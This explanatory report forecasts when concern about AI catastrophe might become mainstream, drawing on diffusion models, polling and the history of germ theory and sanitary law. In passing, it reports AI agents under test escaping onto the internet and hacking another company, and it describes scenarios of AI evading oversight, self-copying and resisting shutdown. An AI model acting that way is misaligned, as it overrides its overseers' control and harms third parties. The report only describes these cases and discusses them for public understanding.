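# How fast AI safety concern becomes mainstream: forecasts from the spread of earlier ideas

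## What counts as AI safety concern becoming mainstream?

AI safety concern is the belief that advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe, slip out of human control or kill everyone, and that these dangers warrant action. For decades only a small circle of mathematicians, philosophers and programmers took the idea seriously. It became a national news story in the United States in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned with a public post accusing the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives". The post drew over 110 million views, Axios reported in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

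In 2014–15 and again in 2023, people who work on AI safety thought their idea was about to break through, so that claim needs stronger evidence than one very busy week online. One source of evidence is how long experts, the public and lawmakers took to accept earlier ideas. Germ theory (the idea that microbes cause disease), environmentalism and nuclear arms control are all well documented. Their timings give a rough guide to how fast AI safety concern might spread, if we first define what has to spread, how far, and from what year to count.

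### Two different worries about AI

The AI risk framing presents advanced AI as a possible cause of catastrophe, loss of human control or extinction. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes two broad paths. People could use very powerful systems to make biological weapons or attack infrastructure, or the systems themselves could evade oversight, copy themselves and resist shutdown. Evan Hubinger, who leads an Anthropic team working on making AI systems do what people intend, used only this framing when he backed Coxon's post. He put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10% and said Anthropic still had no plan for controlling superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability.

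General unease about AI doesn't require an opinion about extinction. For example, a family may want less AI because their electricity bill went up after a data center opened nearby. Worries about privacy and fake content also count. According to Axios, job losses, electricity costs and data centers had been turning Americans against AI well before extinction became a mainstream topic.

Researchers who study news coverage make much the same distinction. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), a study of Swedish news after the release of ChatGPT, coded each article by whether it stressed long-term risk such as extinction, short-term risk such as job losses and misinformation, or no risk. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) summarizes work by Gilardi and colleagues, who proposed four narratives in AI news: existential risk, immediate societal risks, balanced risks, and effective accelerationism, the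 view that AI development should speed up.

Concern about deliberate misuse is hard to classify. In *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Quinnipiac University Poll asked Americans which concerned them more, and 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% chose autonomous AI agents. The 52% may include concern about AI risk as well as general unease, because the AI risk framing covers misuse such as a terrorist using an AI-designed pathogen. The question distinguished between two routes to harm but didn't measure how bad respondents thought the harm would be.

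Campaigners disagree about whether worry about present harms and worry about extinction help each other. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer, in *The AI safety movement needs normies*, that people now feel pressing everyday grievances, but that this "doesn't mean that they don't believe in Skynet", the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films. The commentator Anton Leicht fears that a movement about everything would end up dropping extinction. Some critics of the extinction framing have the opposite concern, that talk of extinction draws attention from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) goes through the premises of that argument and disputes the causal one, on the grounds that companies in for-profit markets commonly lobby for self-regulation whether or not anyone is discussing extinction.

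Given this dispute, forecasters can't assume that the two worries rise together, so growing dislike of AI is poor evidence of growing AI safety concern. In a 2025 Seismic poll that Transformer cites, existential risk ranked last among the public's AI worries in every demographic group, while job loss and surveillance ranked fairly high.

### Five milestones

Mainstreaming is the passage of an idea from a small group to general acceptance. It has no single date, because different groups accept an idea at different times and show it in different ways. Five milestones, each with its own date, make it possible to measure:

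1. Expert acceptance: most specialists in the relevant field treat the idea as sound, or the danger as real enough to deserve serious work. A few famous converts are not enough.
2. Majority concern: more than half of a country's public say they are worried when a pollster asks.
3. Salience: people rank the issue high against other issues. The best test is an open question, where the pollster offers no list to choose from.
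4. First binding law: a government adopts an enforceable rule aimed at the danger itself. For AI, a ban on fake nude images would not count. A duty on developers to guard against catastrophe would.
5. International agreement: states accept obligations toward one another. A joint declaration of worry falls short.

An idea can pass one of these tests and fail the next, as climate change does in the United States. In Gallup's annual Environment poll of March 2026, 44% of adults worried about it a great deal and another 22% a fair amount, a combined majority of 66%. A month earlier, Gallup had asked Americans to name the most important problem facing the country. *Government, immigration top Americans’ concerns* (2026) lists the leading answers as government (29%), immigration (20%), the economy in general (11%) and inflation (8%). Climate was not among them. It is easy for respondents to say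 they worry about climate change when asked, but the open question makes them choose among problems.

Salience also fluctuates from month to month. Immigration fell from 19% in December to 10% in January, then rose to 20% in February. In Gallup's *Most Important Problem* table, economic answers together rose from 28% in July 2026 to 38% in August, then fell to 31% in September. A sensible rule therefore ignores single spikes and dates salience from the point where an issue stays near the top for a while.

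The five need not happen in the order they are numbered. Lawmakers sometimes act on expert advice before most voters have formed a view, and sometimes do nothing for years after a majority has asked them to act. Anyone making a forecast for AI therefore has to give a separate answer for each of the five, or at least say which of them the forecast covers.

### How the idea left its small circle

In 1863 the novelist Samuel Butler imagined machines holding supremacy over people, and in 1951 Alan Turing said that one should expect them to take control at some stage. The mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing as a wartime codebreaker, gave the argument its modern form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good argued that a machine better than every human at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. It could therefore design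 better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still, in what he called an "intelligence explosion". He added that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Good published the paper in *Advances in Computers*, a technical series, and did not call for action.

The idea reached more readers around 2000. Bill Joy, chief scientist at the computer maker Sun Microsystems, warned in *Wired* magazine that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology threatened to make humans an endangered species. That year Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, to work on what he called friendly AI. Over the next decade he and others developed the case on mailing lists and blogs, for a small but devoted audience.

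Attention to the danger surged in 2014. That April, Stephen Hawking, the physicist Max Tegmark and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, published a newspaper article about it. Later that year the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which argued that such a system could outmaneuver humans whenever its goals conflicted with theirs. The book reached the New York Times best-seller list and, by Transformer's account, helped motivate the founding of OpenAI. Most AI researchers were not persuaded. Andrew Ng, one of the best known, compared the concern to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

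In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a volunteer-run non-profit, brought researchers and funders together in Puerto Rico and issued an open letter. Over 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed it by 11 January, when the Cambridge research centre CSER published the text in *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015). Four days later Elon Musk announced $10 million for research grants, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots. The letter has since reached 11,251 signatures, according to the institute's page, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015).

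The signers of the mildly worded letter asked for research on making AI "robust and beneficial" and on avoiding "potential pitfalls", and did not mention extinction. Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, signed it and has since become one of the most prominent skeptics of the extinction argument. The letter is good evidence that safety research had become respectable, but much weaker evidence that the signers held AI safety concern in the full sense.

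OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, letting anyone with a browser talk to a capable AI system. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training more powerful models, and more than 30,000 people signed. A one-sentence statement published on 30 May said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the signers. Meta's leaders did not sign. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, signed as they had in 2015, but the new statement made the signers' concern much clearer.

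That November the British government hosted a summit at Bletchley Park, where Good had once worked. The European Union and twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most advanced models could do serious, even catastrophic, harm. They took on no obligations, so the declaration does not meet the fifth milestone.

### Which year to count from

An idea's start date is the year from which its spread is counted. The most useful choice is the year of the idea's first widely read statement addressed to people able to act on it, though several years could qualify.

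| Start date | Event | Case for | Case against | Years elapsed by 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | Good's paper | First clear version of the modern argument | Technical readership, no call to action | 61 |
| 2000 | Joy's essay, Singularity Institute | Popular magazine, aimed at technologists | AI was one danger of three; the institute's audience was small | 26 |
| 2014–15 | Bostrom's book, open letter | Best-seller readership, then AI researchers and funders | The letter does not mention catastrophe | 11–12 |
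| 2022 | ChatGPT | First direct contact with capable AI for much of the public | A product launch, not a statement of the idea | 4 |
| 2023 | Extinction statement | Explicit, and signed by the heads of leading laboratories | Leaves out years of earlier spread | 3 |

The usual choice is 2014–15 because the two events together meet both parts of the definition. Bostrom's book found a wide readership, and the letter reached the people who build and fund AI, with money following within days. Choosing 2014 or 2015 makes little difference because earlier ideas took decades.

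Joy's essay, from 2000, is hard to rule out. It had plenty of readers, many of them engineers, and might well qualify under a strict reading of the definition. The best reason to pass over it is that little organized effort on AI in particular followed outside a tiny group. Someone who finds that unconvincing would use 2000 instead, and would then conclude that AI safety concern has spread rather slowly. Someone interested only in the general public has a fair case for 2022.

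The choice of starting date changes the forecast. Suppose, for illustration, that a binding law takes 30 years to arrive. Counting from 2000 puts it in 2030, from 2015 in 2045, and from 2023 in 2053. Forecasters also have to apply the same rule to the past cases. If they count from a best-seller for AI safety concern but from the first obscure speculation for germ theory, AI safety concern will seem to spread faster just because its count began at a later stage.

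### Forecasting from a reference class

In 1979, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed that people predict better when they start from the record of similar cases. To estimate when a railway will open, a planner can look up how long fifty comparable railways took, rather than add up the tasks in the schedule, which nearly always gives too early a date. Those fifty railways are the reference class, meaning the full set of comparable past cases, including unfinished ones.

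The lag is the number of years from an idea's start date to a milestone, so the forecast year is the start date plus the lag. If three imaginary ideas reached a milestone after 8, 20 and 35 years and a fourth never did, counting from 2015 gives forecasts of 2023, 2035, 2050 and never. Weighting the four cases equally gives an even chance of arrival by 2035. If the milestone has not been reached by 2026, the 8-year case no longer fits and the forecaster drops it. With three cases left, the chance of arrival by 2035 falls to one in three, and the chance of never rises from one in four to one in three.

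The example also shows why the reference class has to include failures. Germ theory, environmentalism and nuclear arms control are historical analogues, past cases chosen because they seem similar in the relevant ways. People chose them partly because they are famous, and they are famous because they succeeded. Joy's essay adds a failure, since one of its three dangers, runaway nanotechnology, never became a leading public worry. The three successes can suggest how long a concern takes to become accepted if it does, but not how likely that is, and any date for AI calculated from them is only illustrative.

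Rough dates are still useful. A regulator who expects a law within five years should be hiring engineers and drafting test standards now. Campaigners have to choose between persuading officials in private and building a mass movement, and a movement makes more sense if wide concern is close. Protests are still small. Transformer estimated that one against the AI race in San Francisco in March 2026 drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. The most important use of rough dates is to judge whether rules will arrive before dangerous systems do. Hubinger's odds cover the next decade, and a 30-year lag counted from 2015 would bring the law about nine years after that decade ends.

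None of this shows whether the warnings are correct. Most doctors of the early nineteenth century would have agreed that bad air spread cholera, and they were wrong. The science writer Philip Ball argues in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the AI industry imposed the extinction story on the public. That may help explain the idea's recent reach, but it cannot be the whole origin, because Good's paper and Yudkowsky's institute are older than DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, the specialist companies whose leaders have done most to publicize the danger. The origin of a belief does not settle whether it is true, and neither do the experts' estimates. Those that Axios collected range from LeCun's "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" to 99.99% from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, and Hinton, whose own figure is 10–20%, calls all such estimates wild guesses.

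Whether the concern is correct can still affect how fast it spreads. If AI systems are becoming hard to control, accidents will keep happening in public and people will believe the warnings sooner. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had got onto the internet and hacked another company, Hugging Face. By September, Quinnipiac's pollsters were mentioning "rogue AI agents" when they introduced their results.

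## How do ideas spread, and how is their speed measured?

An idea can gain many believers at once after a widely reported accident, but more often people pick it up gradually from friends and colleagues who already hold it. Sociologists call the spread of an idea or practice through a population "diffusion." Marketing researchers later described diffusion with equations, which let forecasters compare its speed across cases. Political scientists have separate models for legislatures, which may do nothing for twenty years and then pass a law in a month.

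### What makes an idea catch on

Everett Rogers (1983), in *Diffusion of Innovations*, opens the standard account of the subject with a failure. Peru's public health service wanted the villagers of Los Molinos to boil their drinking water. A health worker explained that germs cause disease, but the villagers couldn't make sense of the theory, and the campaign failed. Rogers argues that new ideas and products spread faster when people see five properties in them:

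- Relative advantage: people think the new thing is better than what it replaces. Their opinion matters more than the objective benefit.
- Compatibility: it fits their values, experience and needs. Contraception has spread slowly where religion discourages it.
- Simplicity (Rogers lists its opposite, complexity): people can easily understand and use it. Germ theory failed this test in Los Molinos.
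- Trialability: people can try it on a small scale first. In a 1943 study of hybrid corn, every Iowa farmer who adopted the new seed had tested it on part of the farm.
- Observability: other people can see the results. The typical Californian with solar panels in the 1970s had shown them to about six acquaintances.

AI safety concern does badly on most of these. The believer gets no obvious benefit. Nobody can try out a small loss of control over superintelligence, and if precautions work, nothing visible happens. Rogers (2002), in *Diffusion of preventive innovations*, explains that such ideas, where people act now to avoid something bad later, spread slowly, partly because the reward is delayed. *The diffusion of innovations perspective* (2010) gives low-salt diets, burglar alarms and flood insurance as examples. Rogers estimated that blue jeans and pocket calculators took five or six years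 to reach most Americans, while the metric system and seat belts could need several decades, and AI safety concern looks more like seat belts.

A real advantage doesn't guarantee success either. In 1932 August Dvorak designed a keyboard that put 70% of typing on the home row, against 32% for the usual QWERTY layout. Over forty years later almost nobody used it, because manufacturers, typing teachers and typists had all invested in the old one. (Economists have since disputed how much better Dvorak's layout really was.)

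Rogers found that mass media are effective at making people aware of an idea, but that most people decide whether to accept it by asking others like themselves. Adoption tends to take off when it reaches between 10% and 25% of the population, as these personal networks begin to spread the idea. The people promoting an idea usually know much more about it than their audience does, and Rogers thinks this often makes communication harder. An electrician may therefore be better than an AI researcher at explaining AI safety to other electricians.

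People also change an idea as they adopt it, which makes its spread harder to measure. In 1954 Rogers interviewed an Iowa farmer who described many unusual ways of using a new weed spray. Rogers simply recorded him as an adopter, which he later regarded as a mistake. Pollsters could make the same mistake with a voter who agrees that AI threatens humanity but is thinking of layoffs.

### The logistic curve

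A graph of adopters over time usually has an S shape, with a slow start, a steep middle and a flat top. The logistic curve is the simplest equation that produces one. Let F be the share of eventual adopters who have adopted so far. F equals 1 at the ceiling, the level at which the idea stops spreading, which may be well below the whole population. Then:

dF/dt = rF(1 − F)

The number of new adopters depends on how many people can pass the idea on (F) and how many are left to persuade (1 − F). The constant r sets how fast the idea spreads.

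The usual way to compare speeds is the time an idea takes to go from 10% to 90% of its ceiling. Under the logistic equation, the ratio F/(1 − F) grows exponentially at rate r. At 10% the ratio is 1/9 and at 90% it is 9, so it has to grow 81-fold. If T is the time this takes, then e^(rT) = 81, which gives:

T = ln(81)/r ≈ 4.4/r

At a growth rate r of 0.2 per year, an idea takes about 22 years to spread from 10% to 90%. The number of believers doubles every ln(2)/r years at the start, and going from 10% to 90% takes a little over six of those early doubling times. An idea whose following doubled every three years while it was small would therefore need about 19 years.

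The formula leaves out how long the idea takes to reach 10%. For an idea that starts with a few dozen believers, that can be the longest stage of its spread.

### Outside influence and imitation

The logistic curve can't start from zero, because nobody adopts until someone else already has. In 1969 the marketing professor Frank Bass fixed this by giving people two reasons to adopt. Langrené, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The dynamics of innovation diffusion*, survey the many models that have grown out of the original:

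dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

Here p measures outside influence, such as advertising or news reports, which persuades people regardless of how many others have adopted. The parameter q measures imitation, whose effect grows as more people adopt. When p is zero, the equation becomes the logistic curve, with q in place of r.

Take p = 0.03 and q = 0.38, which are fairly typical values for consumer products. At the start, people who haven't adopted do so at a rate of 3% a year. When half of the eventual adopters have joined, imitation adds 0.38 × 0.5, and the rate among the rest is 22% a year. New adoptions peak when the growing pull of imitation no longer makes up for the shrinking number of people left:

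t* = ln(q/p)/(p + q) = ln(12.67)/0.41 ≈ 6.2 years

By then, 46% of the eventual adopters have joined. In the full solution, about 4% have joined after one year, 33% after five and 81% after ten.

If p is cut to 0.001 and q stays the same, the peak moves from 6.2 years to 15.6 but is nearly as high. Two ideas can therefore spread at a similar pace once they get going but reach a majority nearly a decade apart, because one had far less outside help at the beginning. For AI safety concern, p therefore deserves as much attention as q. The release of ChatGPT and the recent run of incidents probably raised p, which a model with a constant p can't represent. In 1994, Bass and his co-authors published a version that multiplies the adoption rate by a factor that changes over time. They meant it for changes such as price cuts, but a forecaster could use it for news.

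If p is larger than q, the adoption curve is not S-shaped. Adoption is fastest on the first day and slows from there, as it might for an idea that people accept from the evening news without waiting for their friends.

### Why early data cannot fix the ceiling

While F is small, 1 − F is close to 1, so growth is close to exponential whatever the ceiling is. Suppose two ideas each start with 1% of the population and follow logistic curves with r = 0.3, but one levels off at 20% and the other at 80%.

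| Years since start | Believers if ceiling is 20% | Believers if ceiling is 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 3.8% | 4.3% |
| 10 | 10.3% | 16.2% |
| 15 | 16.5% | 42.6% |
| 20 | 19.1% | 66.9% |

After five years, the gap in support between a fringe belief and a future consensus is half a percentage point. A poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about one point at that level of support, so it is too imprecise to distinguish them.

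*The Limits to Learning a Diffusion Model* (Baek, Farias and colleagues, 2020) proves that better statistics can't make early forecasts of total adoption reliable. If N people will eventually adopt, any unbiased estimate of N needs on the order of N^(2/3) observed adoptions to be useful, or roughly 10,000 for a million eventual adopters. Under exponential growth, time is proportional to the logarithm of the number of adopters, and the logarithm of N^(2/3) is two-thirds of the logarithm of N. When imitation drives the spread, forecasters therefore have to wait at least two-thirds of the way to the peak. Data on Amazon products and COVID-19 showed the same pattern. The result assumes that every adoption is recorded, so forecasts from occasional polls should do worse.

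In *Accelerating the Adoption of Residential Solar Power Systems* (2026), a Bass curve was fitted to early solar installations. Its forecasts for later quarters were off by 47% on average, because the S shape had not yet appeared in the data. A model of how households weigh up the decision to install solar was off by 16%. *Predicting future insurance markets* (2026) also warns that every method of estimating the Bass model is unreliable early on.

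The ceiling greatly affects whether and when concern reaches a majority, because a majority means half of the whole public rather than half of the eventual believers. With r at 0.2, going from 10% of the public to 50% takes 11 years if everyone is persuadable and 16 if the ceiling is 60%, while concern never reaches 50% if the ceiling is 45%.

Baek and colleagues also find that the rate of imitation is easy to learn from early data, and that a forecaster with outside information about the ceiling can overcome the limit. Past cases can provide such information. Anyone fitting a curve to AI polls should therefore take the ceiling from a source other than the polls, or show the forecast under several possible ceilings.

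### Why beliefs may not spread like products

*Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties* (Centola and Macy, 2007) distinguishes simple contagions, which a person can catch from a single source, from complex contagions, which need two or more. Colds and football scores are simple contagions, while joining a risky protest is usually complex. Telling colleagues that AI could kill everyone may also be complex, because people may want reassurance from more than one source first.

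A complex contagion spreads to a person only after exposure to more than one source. A disease can spread through contact with a single carrier. If each contact passes it on with probability P, the chance of catching it after E contacts is 1 − (1 − P)^E. With P at 10%, twenty contacts with the same person give an 88% chance. For a complex contagion, the chance of adoption stays at zero if only one friend brings the subject up, however often they do so.

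Centola and Macy give four reasons why people might need to hear from several sources before adopting an idea or behavior. Some actions are only worthwhile if enough others join in. A surprising claim is more credible from several people than from one. Early adopters risk looking like deviants until others make the position legitimate. Excitement also builds in groups. Credibility and legitimacy seem the most relevant to AI safety concern, because people who held it were mocked for a long time.

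If people need to hear a complex idea from several sources before adopting it, such ideas spread through social networks differently from news. One acquaintance who links two distant groups is enough to carry news between them, but a complex idea stays in one group until several links join the two. It can then be nearly universal in one community and almost absent in the next. *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (2018) disputes part of this. If people sometimes adopt an idea after hearing it from fewer sources than they normally need, which seems realistic, distant links also speed up the spread of complex ideas.

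Theories of this kind suggest that a committed minority can tip a whole population once it is large enough. Earlier estimates of the necessary size ranged from 10% to 40%. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*. They recruited 194 people online and put them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, software paired people at random and showed each pair a face, and both people typed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Every group soon settled on one name.

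The experimenters then added confederates who always used a different name. In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25% of the total, the old name survived. Some people switched but later went back, and by the last round only 6% of the ordinary participants were using the new name. In the other five groups, confederates made up 25% to 31%, and a majority adopted the new name every time. One pair of groups differed by a single confederate, and the new name took over only in the group with the extra one.

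The experiment is good evidence that tipping points exist but weak evidence about where one would lie for AI. The largest minority to fail was 21% and the smallest to succeed was 25%, which is a very neat split for ten small groups. Centola and colleagues warn that 25% is not universal. Their participants also had no reason to prefer one name over another except to match their partner. Someone deciding whether AI is dangerous has evidence to consider, may have a job at stake, and isn't paid to agree with strangers.

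The confederates also faced no organized opposition. *Evolution of Opinions on Social Networks in the Presence of Competing Committed Groups* simulated two committed camps pushing opposite views. If the opposing camp is above a critical size, the tipping point vanishes, and recruiting more activists brings only gradual gains. That seems closer to the AI debate, where well-funded people argue that the danger is imaginary. Still, sudden changes happen outside the laboratory. *A research agenda for the study of social norm change* cites attitudes toward smoking in public and same-sex marriage, and notes that such changes are hard to predict because they are often not gradual.

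The converts who drifted back raise a further problem. In the basic Bass model nobody ever leaves, which is reasonable for a first purchase and unrealistic for a worry. Langrené and colleagues describe a version that subtracts a term for people who stop. Without its random element, it becomes:

dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F) − μF

where μ is the rate at which believers drop the belief. The spread now stops where people leave as fast as they join. With p = 0.03 and q = 0.38 as before, a dropout rate of 10% a year brings the final level down from 100% of the potential audience to 76%. At 30% a year it is 35%. In other words, an idea can be persuasive enough to convert nearly everyone at some point and still never hold a majority at one time. The equation also allows belief to fall if outside influence dries up, which is one simple way to represent the issue-attention cycle, where interest in a problem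 surges and then fades.

### Why laws may come in jumps

Unlike a person's worry about AI, which can be partial, a law either passes or doesn't. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon examined how issues reached Washington's agenda in the 1970s. He described three streams that mostly run separately: problems officials notice, proposals specialists work on, and politics, including elections and the national mood. Occasionally a disaster or a new administration opens a brief "policy window" in which someone can join the three. People Kingdon called policy entrepreneurs spend years preparing a proposal so that it is ready in time.

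On this view, the lag before a first law depends heavily on luck, and if nobody has drafted a proposal by the time a window opens, the opportunity is lost however worried the public is. A weakness of this view is that analysts can identify a window much more easily after a law has passed than before.

In Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones's theory of punctuated equilibrium, policy as a whole mostly changes in small steps, with rare, dramatic shifts. The theory builds partly on Kingdon's work (Shockley 2017, *Policy Entrepreneurship and Policy Change*). Jones and Baumgartner (2005) argue that this pattern arises because officials can attend to only a few problems at a time, so they ignore most warning signs for too long and then respond all at once.

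Public budgets provide much of the evidence. Between 1985 and 1986, the median Danish program's budget changed by just 1.4%, while energy and environment lost over 20% and foreign affairs and justice gained 13% (Breunig, 2006). Real budgets have more tiny changes and more huge ones than the bell curve that would result if many small independent pressures set them. Baumgartner (2012) describes this combination as "extreme incrementalism" alongside radical change.

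Budgets are not first laws, though, and Segal and Baumgartner (2024) acknowledge in *How budgets change* that nearly all tests of the theory have pooled yearly changes and discarded their order. Forecasters can infer from this work that a long quiet period is poor evidence that nothing will happen, but they can't use it to predict when the quiet period will end.

Berry and Berry (1990), in *State Lottery Adoptions as Policy Innovations*, come closer to a forecast by estimating how likely an American state without a lottery was to adopt one in a given year. Their data cover the 48 contiguous states from 1964, when New Hampshire set up the first modern state lottery, to 1986. A state leaves the data once it adopts a lottery, since it can't adopt again. Only about 3% of the yearly observations were adoptions, but Berry and Berry could still estimate how the chance of adoption varied with elections,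 finances, income, religion and the number of neighboring states that already had a lottery.

| Neighbors with a lottery | Year after an election, average finances | Election year, average finances | Election year, poor finances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 1.3% | 2.1% |
| 2 | 0.6% | 4.2% | 6.3% |
| 4 | 2.2% | 11.0% | 15.2% |
| 6 | 6.5% | 23.4% | 30.0% |

The figures are the estimated chances that a state with average income and religious membership adopts in that year. Neighboring states affect this chance far more, in percentage points, when the state already has reasons to act. A state with a steady 3% chance each year would need about 23 years to reach a 50% chance of having adopted, while a state with a steady 15% chance would need a little over four.

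Applying this model to AI takes some care. Lotteries are popular and raise money, whereas rules on AI developers impose costs on companies that can threaten to leave. Residents could also cross a border to buy tickets, which gave neighboring governments a reason to start their own lotteries. AI laws may not create the same pressure. Most importantly, the model starts from the first state's adoption, so it can help estimate how fast a law will spread once it exists, but not when the first one will pass. *Agenda Setting, Innovation, and State Gay Rights Policy* (Colvin, 2004) applies the same kind of analysis to a more divisive subject, so gay rights laws may be a better comparison than lotteries.

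### Telling the models apart

A close fit to an adoption curve doesn't show which model of spread is right. *Exploring associations between micro-level models of innovation diffusion and emerging macro-level adoption patterns* (2012) simulated 360 cases of adoption under a wide range of network structures and other settings, and Bass curves fitted all of them with r² above 0.98. Centola and Macy note that simple and complex contagions often both produce S-shaped curves. To choose between models, forecasters need to look at where their predictions differ.

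| Model | Distinctive prediction | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic | Growth is symmetrical, and fastest at exactly half the ceiling | A long series of identical poll questions |
| Bass | People with no believing friends convert too, and more of them do so when outside influence rises | Surveys that ask about friends' views, before and after big news |
| Bass with dropouts | Belief can fall, and levels off where losses match gains | Repeat interviews with the same people |
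| Complex contagion | One believing friend has little effect and several have a large one, so belief clusters and then jumps | Surveys that count believing friends; differences between communities |
| Policy windows | Laws follow crises or changes of power, and use proposals that already existed | Dates of events, drafts and votes |
| Punctuated equilibrium | Tiny and huge policy changes are both more common than a bell curve implies | The sizes of many policy changes |
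| State adoption | A state's yearly chance rises with neighbors' adoptions and depends on the election calendar | A yearly record for each state |

Some of these differences are too small for an ordinary poll to detect. In the worked example, adoption is fastest at 46% of the ceiling under the Bass model and at 50% under the logistic one. The models' predictions differ much more about who changes their mind after a shock. Suppose pollsters had interviewed the same few thousand Americans before and after Coxon's resignation post in September 2026. If concern rose about equally among people with and without worried friends, outside influence would be the best explanation. If it rose only among people who already had several worried friends, that would favor complex contagion. And if most of the newly concerned had returned to their old view by the following spring, the dropout rate would matter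 more to the forecast than the rise in September.

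## How long did germ theory take to change medicine and law?

Most doctors accepted germ theory roughly 15 to 20 years after Joseph Lister's 1867 papers on antiseptic surgery, or 35 to 40 years after Ignaz Semmelweis's 1847 handwashing trial. Laws that made sense only if germs cause disease followed in the 1890s. Nobody polled nineteenth-century doctors, so estimates of when they accepted the theory depend on medical journals and historians' judgment.

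The idea also changed as it spread. Michael Worboys (2000), in *Spreading Germs*, argues that British doctors after 1865 had many different germ theories. Depending on the theory, a germ could be a chemical poison, a fungus, a degraded cell or a bacterium, and in 1878 a Liverpool doctor counted at least ten kinds. Doctors eventually settled on the theory that specific living microbes cause specific diseases.

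### Semmelweis's trial in Vienna

Vienna's General Hospital had two maternity clinics. By 1841 doctors and medical students worked in the first and midwives in the second, and women entered one or the other according to the day of the week. Many more died in the first, mostly of childbed fever, an infection after birth. Stang, Standl and Poole (2022), in *A twenty-first century perspective on concepts of modern epidemiology*, recalculated its death rates from Semmelweis's own records:

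| Period (first clinic) | Women admitted | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1840 – October 1846 | 18,793 | 2,117 | 11.3% |
| November 1846 – March 1847 | 1,523 | 75 | 4.9% |
| April 1847 | 312 | 57 | 18.3% |
| June 1847 – February 1849, with handwashing | 6,189 | 122 | 2.0% |

The dip in the second row came before anyone washed their hands in chlorine, while Semmelweis, who regularly performed autopsies, had been replaced by a doctor who rarely did. Deaths rose again when Semmelweis returned. In March 1847 a colleague died after a student's scalpel cut him during an autopsy, and the colleague's body showed the same damage as the bodies of the dead mothers. Semmelweis concluded that doctors were carrying "cadaverous particles" from the dissecting room to the ward, and in mid-May he had them start washing their hands in chlorine. In 1848 both clinics had a death rate of 1.3%.

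This was unusually good evidence for its time. Lynøe, Juth and Eriksson (2025), in *The disservice of publishing preliminary results based on a premature hypothesis*, describe the trial as almost randomized, because the day a woman arrived determined which clinic admitted her. Stang and colleagues are more cautious, since healthier women may have been better able to time their arrival to avoid the first clinic. That could explain some of the gap in death rates between the clinics, but not such a steep fall in deaths within one of them.

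Most professors rejected the theory anyway, partly because they saw the weakest results first. A supporter's report in late 1847 covered only seven months, with a death rate of 3.0%. During that time, staff washed when they entered the ward but not between patients, and they had spread infection from a woman with uterine cancer. Semmelweis's superior, Johann Klein, compared the 3.0% with 5.6% for the months before and attributed the difference to natural variation. Lynøe and colleagues think the 5.6% was a mistake, because Semmelweis's table lists 912 births for February, when the neighboring months had about 300 each. Correcting the 912 to 312 gives an earlier death rate of 7.8%.

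Professor Levy in Copenhagen objected that a trace of matter under a fingernail was too little to kill anyone, and Semmelweis could not explain how it would. He also waited until 1861 to publish his full figures, and died four years later.

Professional pride also slowed acceptance, because doctors who accepted the theory had to admit they had been killing their patients. Semmelweis blamed the very people he needed to persuade. *The evolution of quality in healthcare* (Osman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) contrasts him with Florence Nightingale, who promoted hygiene in the 1850s as a way to save soldiers and so gained the support of military and political leaders.

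Some doctors took Semmelweis's results seriously, contrary to the familiar story that everybody ignored him. *Prophylaxis of Epidemic of Puerperal Fever*, published in an American journal in January 1852, reported his results and called the evidence "overwhelming". Lynøe and colleagues write that many clinicians in Europe adopted chlorine washing while rejecting the theory behind it. By 1864 Joseph Späth, a Viennese professor whom Semmelweis had regarded as a principal opponent, had come to agree with him. Späth thought nearly all obstetricians privately agreed too, though few would admit it.

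### Sanitary laws built on bad air

Britain's Parliament passed its first Public Health Act in 1848, nearly two decades before Lister's papers. Edwin Chadwick, the reformer most responsible for it, believed that the stench of rotting matter caused disease. The Act set up a General Board of Health and let towns create local boards to manage drains and water. The General Board could impose a local board where more than 23 in every 1,000 people died each year. A second major Act, in 1875, consolidated decades of sanitary law and made local authorities across England responsible for sewers, water and refuse.

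The theory that bad air, or miasma, caused disease was wrong but plausible, because filthy districts smelled and their residents died young. People who believed it built London's sewers, so *How did we get here*, a history of ideas about respiratory infection, goes too far when it concludes that the theory offered little basis for controlling disease.

John Snow, a London doctor, proposed in 1849 that cholera spread through water contaminated with sewage. In 1854 he traced an outbreak in Soho to a pump on Broad Street. He then compared houses in south London that bought water from two rival companies, often on the same street. There were 315 cholera deaths per 10,000 houses among customers of the company that drew its water from the sewage-polluted Thames in the city, and 37 per 10,000 among customers of the company that had moved its intake upstream. A committee of the General Board of Health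 examined and rejected Snow's argument that the Broad Street pump had spread the outbreak.

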